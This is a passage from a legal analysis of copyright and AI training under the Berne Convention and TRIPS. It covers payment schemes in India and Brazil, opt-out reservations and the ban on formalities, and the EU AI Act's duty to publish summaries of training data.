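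Schrepel, who writes on competition law, objects that the opinion makes claims about markets without examining them. He counts 34 of its 239 points that state a premise about matters such as prices, bargaining or substitution. Of these, 18 cite no source, and the rest cite sources such as legal scholarship, court rulings, news reports and company blogs. The only measurement of traffic, prices or substitution he finds is a disputed statistic about internet searches that end without a click. He accepts that several of the premises are standard and that a missing source does not make them wrong.

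Schrepel mainly disputes Szpunar's statement that his interpretation leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position" because chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel argues that bargaining strength depends on what each side can do if negotiations fail. The opinion notes that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may become less visible in search results. Google can use another publisher's articles instead. Five competition authorities have examined this market since 2020, according to Schrepel, and the opinion cites none of them.

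This criticism applies most directly to chatbots that fetch articles while answering a question, which that part of the opinion addresses. It also bears on training, because the defence of an opt-out exception assumes that owners who opt out can then sell a licence. If opting out harms a publisher and the developer can easily do without any one publisher, the right to opt out will bring in little money. Low licensing income would then be poor evidence that owners had nothing to lose.

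Szpunar would find that a chatbot's answer may infringe if the chatbot gets round a paywall or other effective barrier to reach an article, or if the answer recognisably reuses the article's expression to the point that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone remains free to repeat facts. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary does not appear to meet this standard for infringement.

The CJEU's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), notes that an Advocate General's advice does not bind the judges, who have begun deliberating. Cornelißen adds that the Court often follows such advice and has not set a date for judgment. If it follows Szpunar here, it will decline to answer the questions about training, and his analysis of the three-step test will remain an adviser's provisional view.

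## Payment, the third step and foreign authors

An exception that passes the first two steps can still fail the third, which forbids unreasonable prejudice to owners' legitimate interests. Payment can keep the prejudice from being unreasonable, as in the Stockholm committee's 1967 example of industrial photocopying. India and Brazil have drafted AI rules that rely on payment, but Brazil's would leave some foreign authors unpaid.

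### What payment makes up for

Payment replaces lost licence fees fairly directly, but it is less clear that the treaties require compensation for sales that copyright owners lose to a model's output.

Senftleben, writing for Wolters Kluwer, argues that authors can rely on displacement at the third step even when a model imitates only their style, and that commercial training without payment raises the question of "parasitic use". Appropriate payment would remove both objections. His displacement argument is in tension with his rejection of the dilution argument at the second step. A government could answer that if copyright does not protect an interest at the second step, that interest is hardly *legitimate* at the third.

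The copying itself is a safer basis for payment, since the developer makes commercial use of whole works without paying their owners. On that basis, the treaties would require a fair price for the copies. They would also allow a government to go beyond this minimum and compensate authors for lost sales.

The Copyright Alliance counts the loss of control, as well as the loss of money, as prejudice. Loss of control cannot be enough by itself, because every exception takes away some control, including the one for paid photocopying that the Stockholm committee approved. The objection is stronger for a novelist who does not want to contribute to AI at any price. An opt-out would help that novelist more than a royalty would. Senftleben's article *Text and Data Mining, Generative AI, and the Copyright Three-Step Test* argues that an opt-out removes the risk of unreasonable prejudice from the outset,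 and recommends payment to offset exceptions that cover commercial development.

### From tape recorders to AI

Many countries already use levies to pay for copying that nobody can monitor. In 1965, West Germany allowed people to record music at home and introduced a levy on the makers of recording equipment. Collecting societies shared out the money. The EU's 2001 copyright directive allows private copying only if owners receive "fair compensation", and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Padawan* (2010) that this compensation must reflect the harm the copying causes.

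Senftleben suggests that a legislature could impose a charge either when a developer trains an AI system or when the system goes on the market. Collecting societies or a royalty fund would distribute the money. He expects this to give authors a continuing income instead of a single licence fee. The charge would also make AI output more expensive, and he notes that a legislature could set the rate high enough to offset some of AI's cost advantage over human authors.

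A charge on training fits the third step more closely than a charge on marketing, because it compensates owners for the copies that the exception permits. However, a developer may have no revenue during training, and the number of works it copies does not reliably predict what the model will earn. A charge on marketing works like the levy on tape recorders and can rise with sales. It can also apply to systems trained abroad, although the three-step test does not require payment for copies made in another country.

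Home taping differs from AI training in that millions of people with tape recorders could never have negotiated licences with composers, while large AI developers already buy licences from publishers. Private-copying levies therefore give more support to the case for payment at the third step than to the claim that training would pass the second.

### Why payment cannot cure a conflict with normal exploitation

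On the strict reading, payment cannot make an exception permissible if it conflicts with normal exploitation. The *American Business Law Journal* article cites WIPO's guide to the Berne Convention for this rule, according to the summary published by Wolters Kluwer.

The reason for this is economic as well as textual. Suppose a publisher charges developers $3,000 for permission to train on a book, and a new law lets any developer use the book for $300. No developer will now pay the publisher more than $300. The statutory royalty makes up part of the loss that the statutory licence caused by undercutting the publisher's price. If selling training licences is a normal exploitation of the book, the paid exception competes with it directly.

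This argument assumes there is a market to undercut. The Copyright Alliance cites estimates that collective licensing earns more than $16 billion a year worldwide, and that the market for AI training data, now in the low billions, will exceed $11 billion within a decade. The first figure covers all collective licensing, so it is weak evidence about training. The second is more relevant, but developers probably spend most of that money on material they particularly want, such as news archives and curated datasets. For a work that no developer would license individually, a levy replaces no sale and may be the owner's only income from AI. The levy that the journal article proposes for most commercial training would have to be proportionate and transparent, with the money distributed fairly.

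### Berne's own compulsory licences

The Berne Convention does allow countries to replace an author's permission with payment in a few situations, without asking about normal exploitation.

| Provision | What a country may license | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11bis(2) | Broadcasting, retransmission and public playing of broadcasts | Equitable remuneration; moral rights unaffected |
| Article 13 | New sound recordings of a musical work | The author must already have authorised a recording of any words; equitable remuneration |
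| Appendix | Translation and reprinting of published works in developing countries | Mainly for teaching or research; waiting periods of one to seven years; just compensation; almost no exports |

None of these provisions fits AI training. Training does not broadcast anything, so Article 11bis(2) doesn't apply. A government could try to stretch Article 13 to cover the songs in a music generator's training files, but it would still need another basis for books, pictures and the recordings themselves. The Appendix, which might look promising for India, was designed for textbook shortages and provides for licences on individual works, to an applicant who has normally asked the owner first.

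A general training licence must therefore rely on Article 9(2) and pass all three steps. The special provisions also lend some support to the strict reading, because when the drafters wanted to allow paid use without the owner's consent, they did so in specific articles with specific limits. For recorded music, the Rome Convention also permits compulsory licences only as far as they are compatible with that Convention.

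### India's mandatory licence

India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) proposed a general training licence in a working paper of 8 December 2025. According to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, developers would have the right to train on all works to which they had lawful access, and would pay royalties set under statute. The working paper rejects both a free exception for commercial text and data mining and a broad expansion of fair dealing, India's exception for purposes such as research and criticism.

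Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) explains that owners could not opt out. The royalties would depend on developers' revenue, and a new central body, CRCAT, would collect them. Owners would have to register their works to receive a share, which raises a separate question about formalities. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* adds that developers would owe royalties retrospectively.

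The proposal reversed the government's earlier position. According to SpicyIP's *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026), the commerce ministry thought in February 2024 that existing law was adequate and that developers needed permission for commercial uses beyond fair dealing. The post also criticises the working paper for creating new rights without analysing the duties and liabilities that would come with them.

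India would have a good case at the third step. Royalties would reach owners who lack the means to negotiate, and the retrospective charge would cover past training, which an opt-out cannot undo. Basing royalties on revenue is less convincing, because a developer that gives its model away might owe very little, no matter how many works it copied or how many sales their owners lost.

The second step is the main difficulty because the licence would cover works that publishers already license for training, and no publisher could withdraw from it, whereas owners could withdraw from the private agreement in the music case. The government could reply with Senftleben's point that individual licensing favours large catalogues. That strongly supports collective payment, but on the strict reading it does not answer the objection that the law displaces an existing market.

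An opt-out would improve India's position. Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, proposed one during the consultation, according to BananaIP. It would let owners reserve publicly accessible online works in machine-readable form and other works through contracts or licence terms. If the government added this to its royalty scheme, publishers could opt out and keep selling licences, while owners who stayed in would still be paid. But developers would lose guaranteed access to all works, which is the scheme's main attraction for them.

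The proposal has since stalled. The consultation closed on 7 January 2026, and the committee had promised a second paper by February. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported on 4 October that the second paper was not yet ready.

The Delhi High Court took a different approach on 24 July 2026, when it refused to grant the news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that Justice Amit Bansal held that OpenAI's training appeared to be fair dealing on the facts of the case. The judge also thought that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from many sources. That is a reason to avoid thousands of separate negotiations, but not a reason to reject a single royalty paid to a central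 body. If the provisional ruling stands, India could end up allowing training without payment under existing law, which would be harder to defend at the third step than the working paper's scheme.

### Brazil's right to payment

Brazil's AI bill (2338/2023) combines payment with a right to refuse. *Indicação 76/2026* (Gandelman, 2026) reproduces the bill's copyright provisions. Article 63 lets research and educational institutions, museums, archives and libraries use works for AI research without paying. They must have lawful access and no commercial purpose, and must not harm owners' economic interests or compete with the works' normal exploitation. Institutions tied to companies that supply AI systems cannot use the exception, so a company cannot use it to have an affiliated institute copy works on its behalf.

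Outside that exception, Article 64 lets owners prohibit the use of their works, and Article 65 requires developers to pay for the works they use. Owners can negotiate collectively or directly, and may charge nothing. The payment must take into account the developer's size and how far the system's output competes with the original works. Lost sales can therefore affect how much developers pay, but they do not determine whether training is lawful.

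This combination should do better under the test than India's plan. Owners who want to sell licences can refuse free use, and those who never think of refusing still have a claim to payment. Some of the government's own arguments are less helpful. In September 2025 the Culture Ministry's copyright department told the Chamber of Deputies, Brazil's lower house, that mining exceptions fail two of the three steps (Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais, *Direitos de autor e direitos conexos no PL 2338/2023*, 2025). Those two must include the first step or the second, and on the strict reading payment cures only a failure of the third. The ministry therefore needs the right to refuse in Article 64 at least as much as the payment in Article 65.

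The bill also gives owners less control than current Brazilian law does. The ministry says current law requires prior, express permission and has no fair use defence. When it compares authors' constitutional rights with the bill, it lists nothing in the bill that matches the right to authorise a use in advance.

Gandelman, who chairs the copyright committee of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers, warned in July 2026 that some in the Chamber wanted to delete all or part of the copyright section, and that this could endanger rights under Berne and Rome. Deleting the section would not by itself breach either treaty, since Brazil would still require permission. The risk of a breach would be greater if deputies replaced it with an exception allowing commercial use without payment.

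Another objection is that the money may not reach authors. Sérgio Branco, a director of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, raised it at a hearing on 3 August 2026, recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026). Under Article 65, payment goes to whoever holds the economic rights, often a company, while AI output may also take work away from the person who wrote the original. This matters under Berne because the third step protects the author's interests. The government has asked the Chamber's rapporteur to give individuals a right to payment that they cannot waive or transfer, according to the Conselho de Comunicação Social's *Impactos na comunicação social do PL 2338/2023* (2026).

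The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber in March 2025, according to Senado Federal records. In June 2026 the Chamber's president postponed a vote until the two houses could agree, Correio do Povo reports in *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. On 3 August the Chamber's special committee had still not received its rapporteur's report, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

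### May a country pay only authors whose own country pays?

Article 65 contains a reciprocity condition that could cause Brazil more trouble than the payment itself. The article grants payment only to Brazilian owners, foreigners living in Brazil, and people living in countries that give Brazilians equivalent protection. If a country does not give that protection, the bill forbids anyone to charge the developer for its residents' works.

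If a developer in Brazil trained on a novel by an American living in Chicago, the American would probably receive nothing, because American law does not guarantee Brazilian authors a payment for training. A Brazilian whose novel was in the same collection would be paid. Article 5(1) of Berne entitles the American to the rights, including new ones, that Brazil's laws "do now or may hereafter grant to their nationals". Article 3 of TRIPS likewise requires WTO members to treat each other's nationals no less favourably than their own.

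TRIPS accepts the exceptions to national treatment that Berne contains. Berne allows reciprocity for the length of protection, for example, and for an artist's share in the resale price of a painting. It has no such exception for copying payments. The drafters listed the cases where they wanted reciprocity, which suggests that countries cannot add others.

Article 4 of TRIPS creates a separate problem by requiring most-favoured-nation treatment. An advantage that a member gives to one country's nationals must also go to the nationals of every other WTO member. If France introduced a matching payment and Brazil began paying French authors, Brazil would have to pay American authors too. Article 4 exempts reciprocity that Berne permits, but that exemption does not cover this case.

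Brazil could reply that the condition depends on where people live, not on their nationality. But most people living in the United States are not Brazilian, and the bill appears to entitle Brazilian owners to payment wherever they live. Brazil could also reply that its existing copyright law already contains a reciprocity rule, to which the bill refers, but a country cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty. The ministry says Berne ranks above ordinary Brazilian statutes, so a Brazilian court might refuse to apply the condition to authors whom Berne protects.

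A government might also describe its payments as support for culture rather than copyright. That description could work for grants paid from general taxes, since Berne does not require countries to subsidise foreign writers. It is much less plausible for Article 65, under which a developer owes money because it used a particular owner's work. Levies can fall between the two. In *Amazon v Austro-Mechana* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that half the money from Austria's private-copying levy could go to social and cultural institutions, provided that the institutions benefited those entitled to compensation and did not discriminate.

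Reciprocity is easier to defend for performers, record producers and broadcasters, because TRIPS requires national treatment for them only for the rights that it grants. TRIPS gives record producers a right over reproduction, so a payment that replaced that right would probably have to include foreign producers. A new right to a share of AI companies' sales might not have to include them.

A hypothetical example shows why a country might be tempted to exclude foreign authors from payment. Suppose its AI developers would owe 100 million dollars a year if they paid for every work they used. Domestic works account for 20 per cent of the use, works from countries with a matching payment for 10 per cent, and works from all other countries for 70 per cent.

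| | Everyone shares | Others excluded, total unchanged | Others excluded, developers keep the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic owners | $20 million | $66.7 million | $20 million |
| Owners in matching countries | $10 million | $33.3 million | $10 million |
| All other owners | $70 million | nothing | nothing |
| Cost to developers | $100 million | $100 million | $30 million |

If the total stays the same, domestic owners more than triple their income by excluding most foreigners. Brazil's bill resembles the last column because it forbids charging for works from countries without reciprocity. Developers would save 70 million dollars, and Brazilian authors would gain nothing. The rule could even hurt them. If Portugal had no matching payment, a developer that wanted Portuguese text could save money by using novels from Lisbon instead of São Paulo.

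Excluding foreign authors also makes the exception harder to defend under the three-step test. The music panel counted losses to owners from every country, so payments to Brazilians would not make up for prejudice to an unpaid American. The American could still prohibit the use under Article 64, but an American who had not done so would receive nothing for uses under the exception.

India's plan does not expressly distinguish between Indian and foreign owners, but its registration requirement could have a similar effect. In the example, suppose every domestic owner registered but foreign owners registered only a tenth of their works, measured by use. If CRCAT shared the whole 100 million dollars among registered works, domestic owners would receive about 71 million. A challenger would have to show that a rule worded the same for everyone treated foreigners less favourably in practice.

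## Opt-outs and the ban on formalities

India's plan would pay only owners who register their works, and the EU lets commercial developers train on any work whose owner has not objected. Under both, authors who do nothing end up with less than those who register or object. Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention limits such rules by forbidding countries to make authors' rights depend on formalities. Scholars disagree about whether the EU's opt-out violates this ban, and much of the disagreement concerns the three-step test.

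### Why Berne bans formalities

The 1886 Convention did not ban formalities. It protected authors abroad only if they had completed the formalities of the work's country of origin, such as registering a book or depositing a copy. When a publisher issued a book in several countries at once, it was unclear which was the country of origin. Reformers had discussed dropping formalities as early as 1858, and the Convention's members agreed to do so in Berlin in 1908. *The Great Flip*, a blog post by Badwal and Lokesh Vyas, traces the change to confusion over the country of origin and to the trouble courts had enforcing authors' rights.

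Article 5(2) now provides that "the enjoyment and the exercise" of an author's rights "shall not be subject to any formality". Enjoyment concerns whether the right exists, so a country breaks the rule if it grants copyright only on registration. Exercise concerns whether the author can use the right, so a country also breaks the rule if it makes foreign authors register before they can sue. (American law still requires registration before a lawsuit, but only for American works.) In 1931 Berne's members rejected Turkey's application to join because Turkish law made translation rights depend on a deposit, as Vyas and Badwal recall in a second post. TRIPS incorporates the ban, and its Article 62 allows reasonable formalities for patents, trademarks and several other rights, but not for copyright.

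The next sentence of Article 5(2) leaves "the extent of protection" to the law of the country where the author claims it. The Convention doesn't define this phrase, "enjoyment" or "exercise". Roughly, a rule on the extent of protection determines what a right covers. A country might, for example, give poets control over public recitals only until a poem is published. That rule narrows the right, but the poet doesn't have to file or declare anything.

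### How a reservation works in the EU

Article 4(3) of the 2019 directive requires owners who opt out to reserve their works "in an appropriate manner". For online material, that means a machine-readable form, and recital 18 mentions metadata (information embedded in a file) and a website's terms and conditions. For other works, a contract or a public declaration may be enough.

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations of rights. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that most of the largest American and European developers have also signed a voluntary EU code of practice, promising to follow machine-readable preferences.

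The directive does not suggest wording or a file format for a reservation. *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne* (Bersh, 2024) gives an example of the resulting confusion. In 2021, Creative Commons, which publishes standard licences for sharing works freely, issued a four-page statement with a nineteen-step flow chart to show that its licences did not reserve anything under Article 4.

Many websites use robots.txt, a text file that tells crawlers which pages to stay away from. The format is much older than generative AI. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google stressed in October 2026 that the standard covers crawling, not how anyone uses the content afterwards. A publisher that wanted to appear in search results but keep its pages out of AI training therefore had to find out which crawler or setting each company used for training and block each one.

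### What courts have accepted as machine-readable

The leading case on reservations concerns a photograph by Robert Kneschke. LAION, a German non-profit that compiles open datasets for AI training, downloaded it from a stock agency's website in 2021 and compared it with a text description. The agency's terms of service banned "automated programs" from scraping or downloading its material, but the ban was written in ordinary prose. Kneschke argued that the ban was a valid reservation, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*.

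The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under Germany's exception for scientific research, which owners cannot opt out of. But the court suggested that the agency's sentence might have been machine-readable, Law360 reported. If so, a commercial company that copied the same picture could have lost.

The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. Like the lower court, it accepted that LAION could rely on the research exception, but it disagreed about the reservation. *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Nägele, Henn and colleagues, 2026) explains that the court also allowed LAION to rely on the general mining exception, because the agency had not reserved the picture in machine-readable form. ECIJA's *Germany* adds that a plain-text clause was not enough in 2021, and that Kneschke had to prove that software could have identified and processed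 the clause at the time of the download.

The date of the download matters because language models can now read a website's terms without difficulty. An owner whose work was downloaded in 2026 should find it easier to show that a prose reservation was machine-readable. The burden of proof is a more lasting problem. Bersh cites commentary under which the developer must show that the owner had not opted out, but under the Hamburg ruling, owners need evidence of what crawlers could do on a particular day, perhaps years earlier. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending before Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Both Hamburg courts left open how the law should treat any AI training after the download.

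Courts elsewhere in Europe have also disagreed. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* compares two of their rulings, neither of which concerned AI training. In late 2024 an Amsterdam court held in *DPG Media v HowardsHome* that the directive requires no single technical standard, but that automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process a reservation. In October 2025 a Danish court was more lenient and accepted that a ban on scraping in a website's published data policy could be enough.

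Advocate General Szpunar is closer to the Dutch view in the part of his opinion that he advises the Court of Justice not to reach. According to Cornelißen, he treats robots.txt as a common and suitable method of opting out, and he accepts Google-Extended, a setting that lets websites refuse Google permission to train on their pages. In his view, a reservation in a website's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers reliably understand it. He would prefer uniform standards and expects them to arrive.

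None of these rulings requires owners to use an official form, which makes a reservation look less like registration. But without one, an author can write an objection that any human reader would understand and still lose because a crawler could not process it.

### The shared robots.txt signal

At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would support a common way for websites to refuse AI training. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* describes how it works. A robots.txt file normally names a crawler and then lists the pages it should avoid. Under the proposal, a website can name a purpose, such as training, in place of the crawler's name. A few lines can then cover every participating company, and many existing crawlers should be able to read them because the file's syntax stays the same.

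Kelley, who works for Anthropic, submitted the signal as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one. Cooper points out that the IETF's own working group on AI preferences has two other drafts further along. She thinks the signal could still become the standard in practice, since all four companies have committed to support it by 2027.

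The signal covers only some uses of AI. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and says the signal covers "foundational generative AI training", so whether it applies to later fine-tuning could be disputed. Accounts differ on whether it affects chatbots that fetch pages while answering a question. Cornelißen writes that it covers only training, but *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google will also apply it to Gemini's use of fetched pages. Cooper regrets that the proposal has no matching setting for search.

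Rijo also reports that from 1 March 2027 Microsoft will no longer treat two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as an AI opt-out. Websites that rely on them will have to switch to another method to keep their opt-out. If a tag was a valid reservation under EU law, a company's decision to ignore it shouldn't change that, because the directive and the courts determine what is valid. Still, an author who has to reserve the same work again whenever the technology changes is in a similar position to one who must keep renewing a registration.

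### Formality or limit on an exception

Bersh argues that Article 4 breaches Berne because copyright should protect a work automatically from its creation, while the directive protects it against mining only if the owner reserves their rights. The *American Business Law Journal* article also treats the reservation as a forbidden formality. Bersh relies heavily on Jane Ginsburg, an American copyright scholar, who accepts that an opt-out differs from the old rules on registration and notice because an author has copyright without opting out. But Ginsburg thinks a rule can also impose a formality at "the back end", by making the scope of an existing right depend on a declaration.

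Stef van Gompel, a specialist in copyright formalities, and Senftleben disagree. They argue that an opt-out affects the extent of protection, which Berne leaves largely to national law. Van Gompel draws on a 1909 Dutch commentary, under which countries could attach "internal conditions" to the extent of protection. On their view, the author still has an enforceable copyright in the work, and the law has only created an exception for one use and let the author opt out of it.

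Vyas and Badwal accept that an opt-out may be a formality in practice, but argue that Berne does not prohibit every formality. They rely mainly on the treaty's negotiating history. In 1884 a German delegate, Dr Meyer, explained that "formalities and conditions" meant whatever an author had to do for rights to arise, and the conference agreed. In 1908 Germany distinguished between internal conditions, which form part of the protection itself, and external ones, which the author must fulfil to obtain it. The new ban applied only to external conditions.

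However, the 1908 remark fits poorly with this position. Germany's examples of the external conditions that the ban would remove included "the express prohibition of reproduction and the reservation of rights" in notices at the head of a work, which is similar to what the EU now asks of authors online. Vyas and Badwal could reply that the old notices secured protection generally, whereas a reservation under Article 4 concerns only mining. This difference is real, but it does not make the reservation an internal condition in Germany's sense, because a reservation is something the author has to do, unlike the rule that a poem must be unpublished.

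Both sides can also cite Article 10*bis*, which lets countries allow newspapers to reprint articles on current economic, political or religious topics unless the author has expressly reserved them. A similar reservation had been in the Convention from the start, and the 1908 conference kept it while banning formalities. Ginsburg acknowledges that the conference did not consider it a formality, which helps the defenders of opt-outs. But Article 10*bis* appears in the records of the 1967 conference as a special rule, and Ginsburg agrees with Vyas and Badwal that countries cannot extend it to other uses. The drafters would hardly have needed to include a reservation in this article if countries were already free to attach one to any exception.

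Later practice favours the defenders somewhat more. Since the 1960s the Nordic countries, which belong to Berne, have used extended collective licensing, under which a collecting society can license works by authors who never joined it, unless they opt out. Unlike Article 4, these systems normally pay authors who neither join nor opt out.

The wording of Article 5(2) suggests that a country cannot use its freedom over the extent of protection to go below the Convention's minimum. National law governs that extent "apart from the provisions of this Convention", and one of those provisions is the reproduction right. Ginsburg's position follows the same logic. If an exception is "already Berne-compatible", an opt-out gives authors more than the treaty requires and does no harm. If the exception fails the three-step test, the opt-out is a forbidden formality, because authors must make a declaration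 to recover a right that they should have had automatically.

Bersh therefore has to show that the EU's exception fails the test. Bersh argues that it fails the first step because every company that mines data can use it, so its coverage is 100 per cent. Opt-outs don't reduce that figure, in Bersh's view, because every developer still has something to mine if even one owner fails to object. This reasoning is too broad, because it would rule out almost any exception defined by an activity. An exception for classroom copying, for example, benefits 100 per cent of the teachers who copy for their classes. Bersh accepts that the EU's exception may well pass the second step, and that the opt-out could help it pass the third.

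One of the EU's best arguments at the second step is that owners who reserve their works can still sell licences for training, but this argument creates a difficulty under Article 5(2). If a panel accepted it but thought the exception would otherwise conflict with normal exploitation, authors would keep their minimum right under Berne only by making a reservation, which Ginsburg's argument rules out. The opt-out is therefore safest under Article 5(2) if the exception would pass the second step without it.

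A defender of the EU could object that this favours less generous laws. Japan gives authors no general right to refuse, so nobody can accuse it of imposing a formality on refusal. But Japan gains little, because its exception must pass the three-step test without the help of an opt-out. A panel could also take a more moderate view, counting the opt-out as one reason why the harm to authors is reasonable without assuming that every author will use it. Ginsburg accepts that an exception is more likely to pass the third step if the ability to opt out reduces that harm.

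### Whether refusal works in practice

The better an opt-out works, the more it should count in an exception's favor under the three-step test. Senftleben argues that a reservation system can reduce an exception's effect on normal exploitation. Van Gompel makes a similar point about paid exceptions, since an author who opts out of the payment scheme keeps full control. These arguments are convincing for a news publisher with its own website and lawyers, but weaker for a freelance photographer whose pictures are on hundreds of sites.

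One problem is that a reservation may come too late. Bersh cites commentary that treats a reservation as applying only to future copying, so copies that a developer has already made remain lawful. The new signal has the same limit, since a crawler that visited a website in 2024 could not have read a line added in 2026.

Authors have more difficulty reserving rights over copies on other people's sites. Metadata can disappear when someone saves a picture for the web or posts it on social media, and a robots.txt file applies only to the website that hosts it. Kneschke depended on the wording chosen by the stock agency. The directive refers to works whose use the owner has reserved, not to particular copies, so an author could argue that one valid reservation covers the work everywhere. That would protect authors much better, but a developer that found an unmarked copy could not reliably know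 about a reservation made elsewhere. If the reservation covers only the copy that carries it, developers can check for it easily, but authors lose control as soon as somebody reposts the work.

Some crawlers ignore opt-out signals. The EU's exception does not cover their copying, but a panel might still consider that copying, because a right to refuse reduces the harm to authors only if they can find out when a developer has disregarded it. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar responds that the AI Act requires developers of large models to publish a summary of their training data. Such a summary is unlikely to reveal the use of a single photograph.

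Authors who lack the technical knowledge to make a reservation may put their work behind a paywall instead, which protects it better but makes it harder for readers to find. Writing about press publishers, Schrepel asks whether the weaker side has an effective way to refuse. For authors who can refuse effectively, an opt-out is a good defence of the exception at the second and third steps, but for the rest, payment would be a better one. A law that provided payment for authors who stayed silent and let others refuse would rely less on the opt-out, so it would be less exposed to the objection about formalities.

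### A site signal, a tag or a register

A legislature that wants an opt-out can attach it to a website, to each work, or to a central list. The table compares these three methods, assuming in each case that the law recognises no other.

| Method | Who has to act | Main weakness | Resemblance to a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site-level signal, such as robots.txt | Whoever runs the website, once for all its pages | Does not follow a work to other sites | Weakest, although authors depend on the site's operator |
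| Work-level tag, such as metadata in an image | The author or publisher, for each file | Software can strip it, and older copies lack it | Strong, since it resembles the notices that Berne's members abolished in 1908 |
| Central register | The owner, by filing with an office | Owners must know about it and list their works | Strongest, since the owner has to register |

A register of opt-outs would handle reposted works best. The European Parliament's March 2026 resolution would place one with the EU's intellectual property office. If it identified works reliably, developers could check a picture against it wherever they found the picture, so reposting would no longer defeat the opt-out. Developers would also have more certainty than they do under the Hamburg and Danish rulings.

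It also comes closest to what Article 5(2) prohibits. A Japanese novelist would have to file with an office in Spain to stop commercial developers in the EU from copying a book, and the ban exists mainly to spare foreign authors such filings. If each of the WTO's 166 members set up its own register, a novelist with ten books would have to make 1,660 entries to reserve the rights to all of them in every member. An international register would reduce the work, but the author would still have to register.

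The legal effect of not registering matters as much as the filing itself. A register is mainly a convenience if it is optional and a robots.txt line or a clear sentence on the author's website counts equally. But if the law treats unregistered works as free to use, authors must register to exercise their reproduction right against developers. The defence based on the extent of protection is then at its weakest, and the country would need to show that its exception passes the three-step test even for authors who never register.

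India's plan raises a different version of this problem, because owners would register to be paid rather than to opt out. A collecting body has to know whom to pay, and asking an owner to make a claim does not deny the owner's right. But if the exception passes the third step only because it pays authors, a rule that unregistered authors receive nothing removes that justification. India could reduce the risk by holding unregistered owners' money for them, searching for them, and accepting late claims. Sharing their money among registered owners would be much harder to reconcile with Article 5(2).

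## Transparency duties, trade secrets and source-code clauses

An author who has opted out of training, or who has a claim to payment for it, needs to know whether a developer used the work. A model's output rarely reveals this, and the developer holds the records. The EU and California therefore impose transparency duties that require developers to disclose a summary of their training data, but many copyright owners want a list of individual works. Developers object that such a list would expose trade secrets, which TRIPS protects. Several newer trade agreements also forbid governments from demanding source code.

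### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The duty covers open-source models and every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. Developers must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

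The required detail depends on where the data came from. Developers must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data they used for a given type of content, such as text or images. For works licensed from copyright owners, they need only say that they have licences and what types of content these cover. For material they scraped themselves, they must name their crawlers, give the dates of collection and list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by amount of content scraped. Smaller companies may list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

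A developer that scraped a million domains would therefore list 100,000 of them. A journalist could probably find a big newspaper's website on the list, but would not learn which articles the developer used. A poet's small personal website might not be listed at all. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell owners on request whether they scraped a particular domain. It decided against requiring a list of works because the Act asks only for a summary, which its recitals say should be "generally comprehensive" instead of technically detailed and should respect trade secrets.

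The European Federation of Journalists objects that the form reveals only the top 10 per cent of domains and lets companies avoid disclosure by invoking trade secrets. It is right about the domains, but its complaint about trade secrets is less accurate. The Commission took secrecy into account when it decided what to ask for, and the form gives developers no general right to leave a required answer blank.

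The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Compliance has been slow and partial. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. By August there were 39, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin. The Lab found that no developer had named the websites it crawled. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but not which version, so a copyright owner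 cannot look up which pages that version contained.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) gives categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals" where the form asks for domain names. The Commission's notice calls for publication by the day of release, but the model reached the EU market on 23 April 2026 and the first version of the summary is dated 29 July.

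The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It approached companies that had not published the form or had ignored informal questions. A company that still doesn't answer risks a fine.

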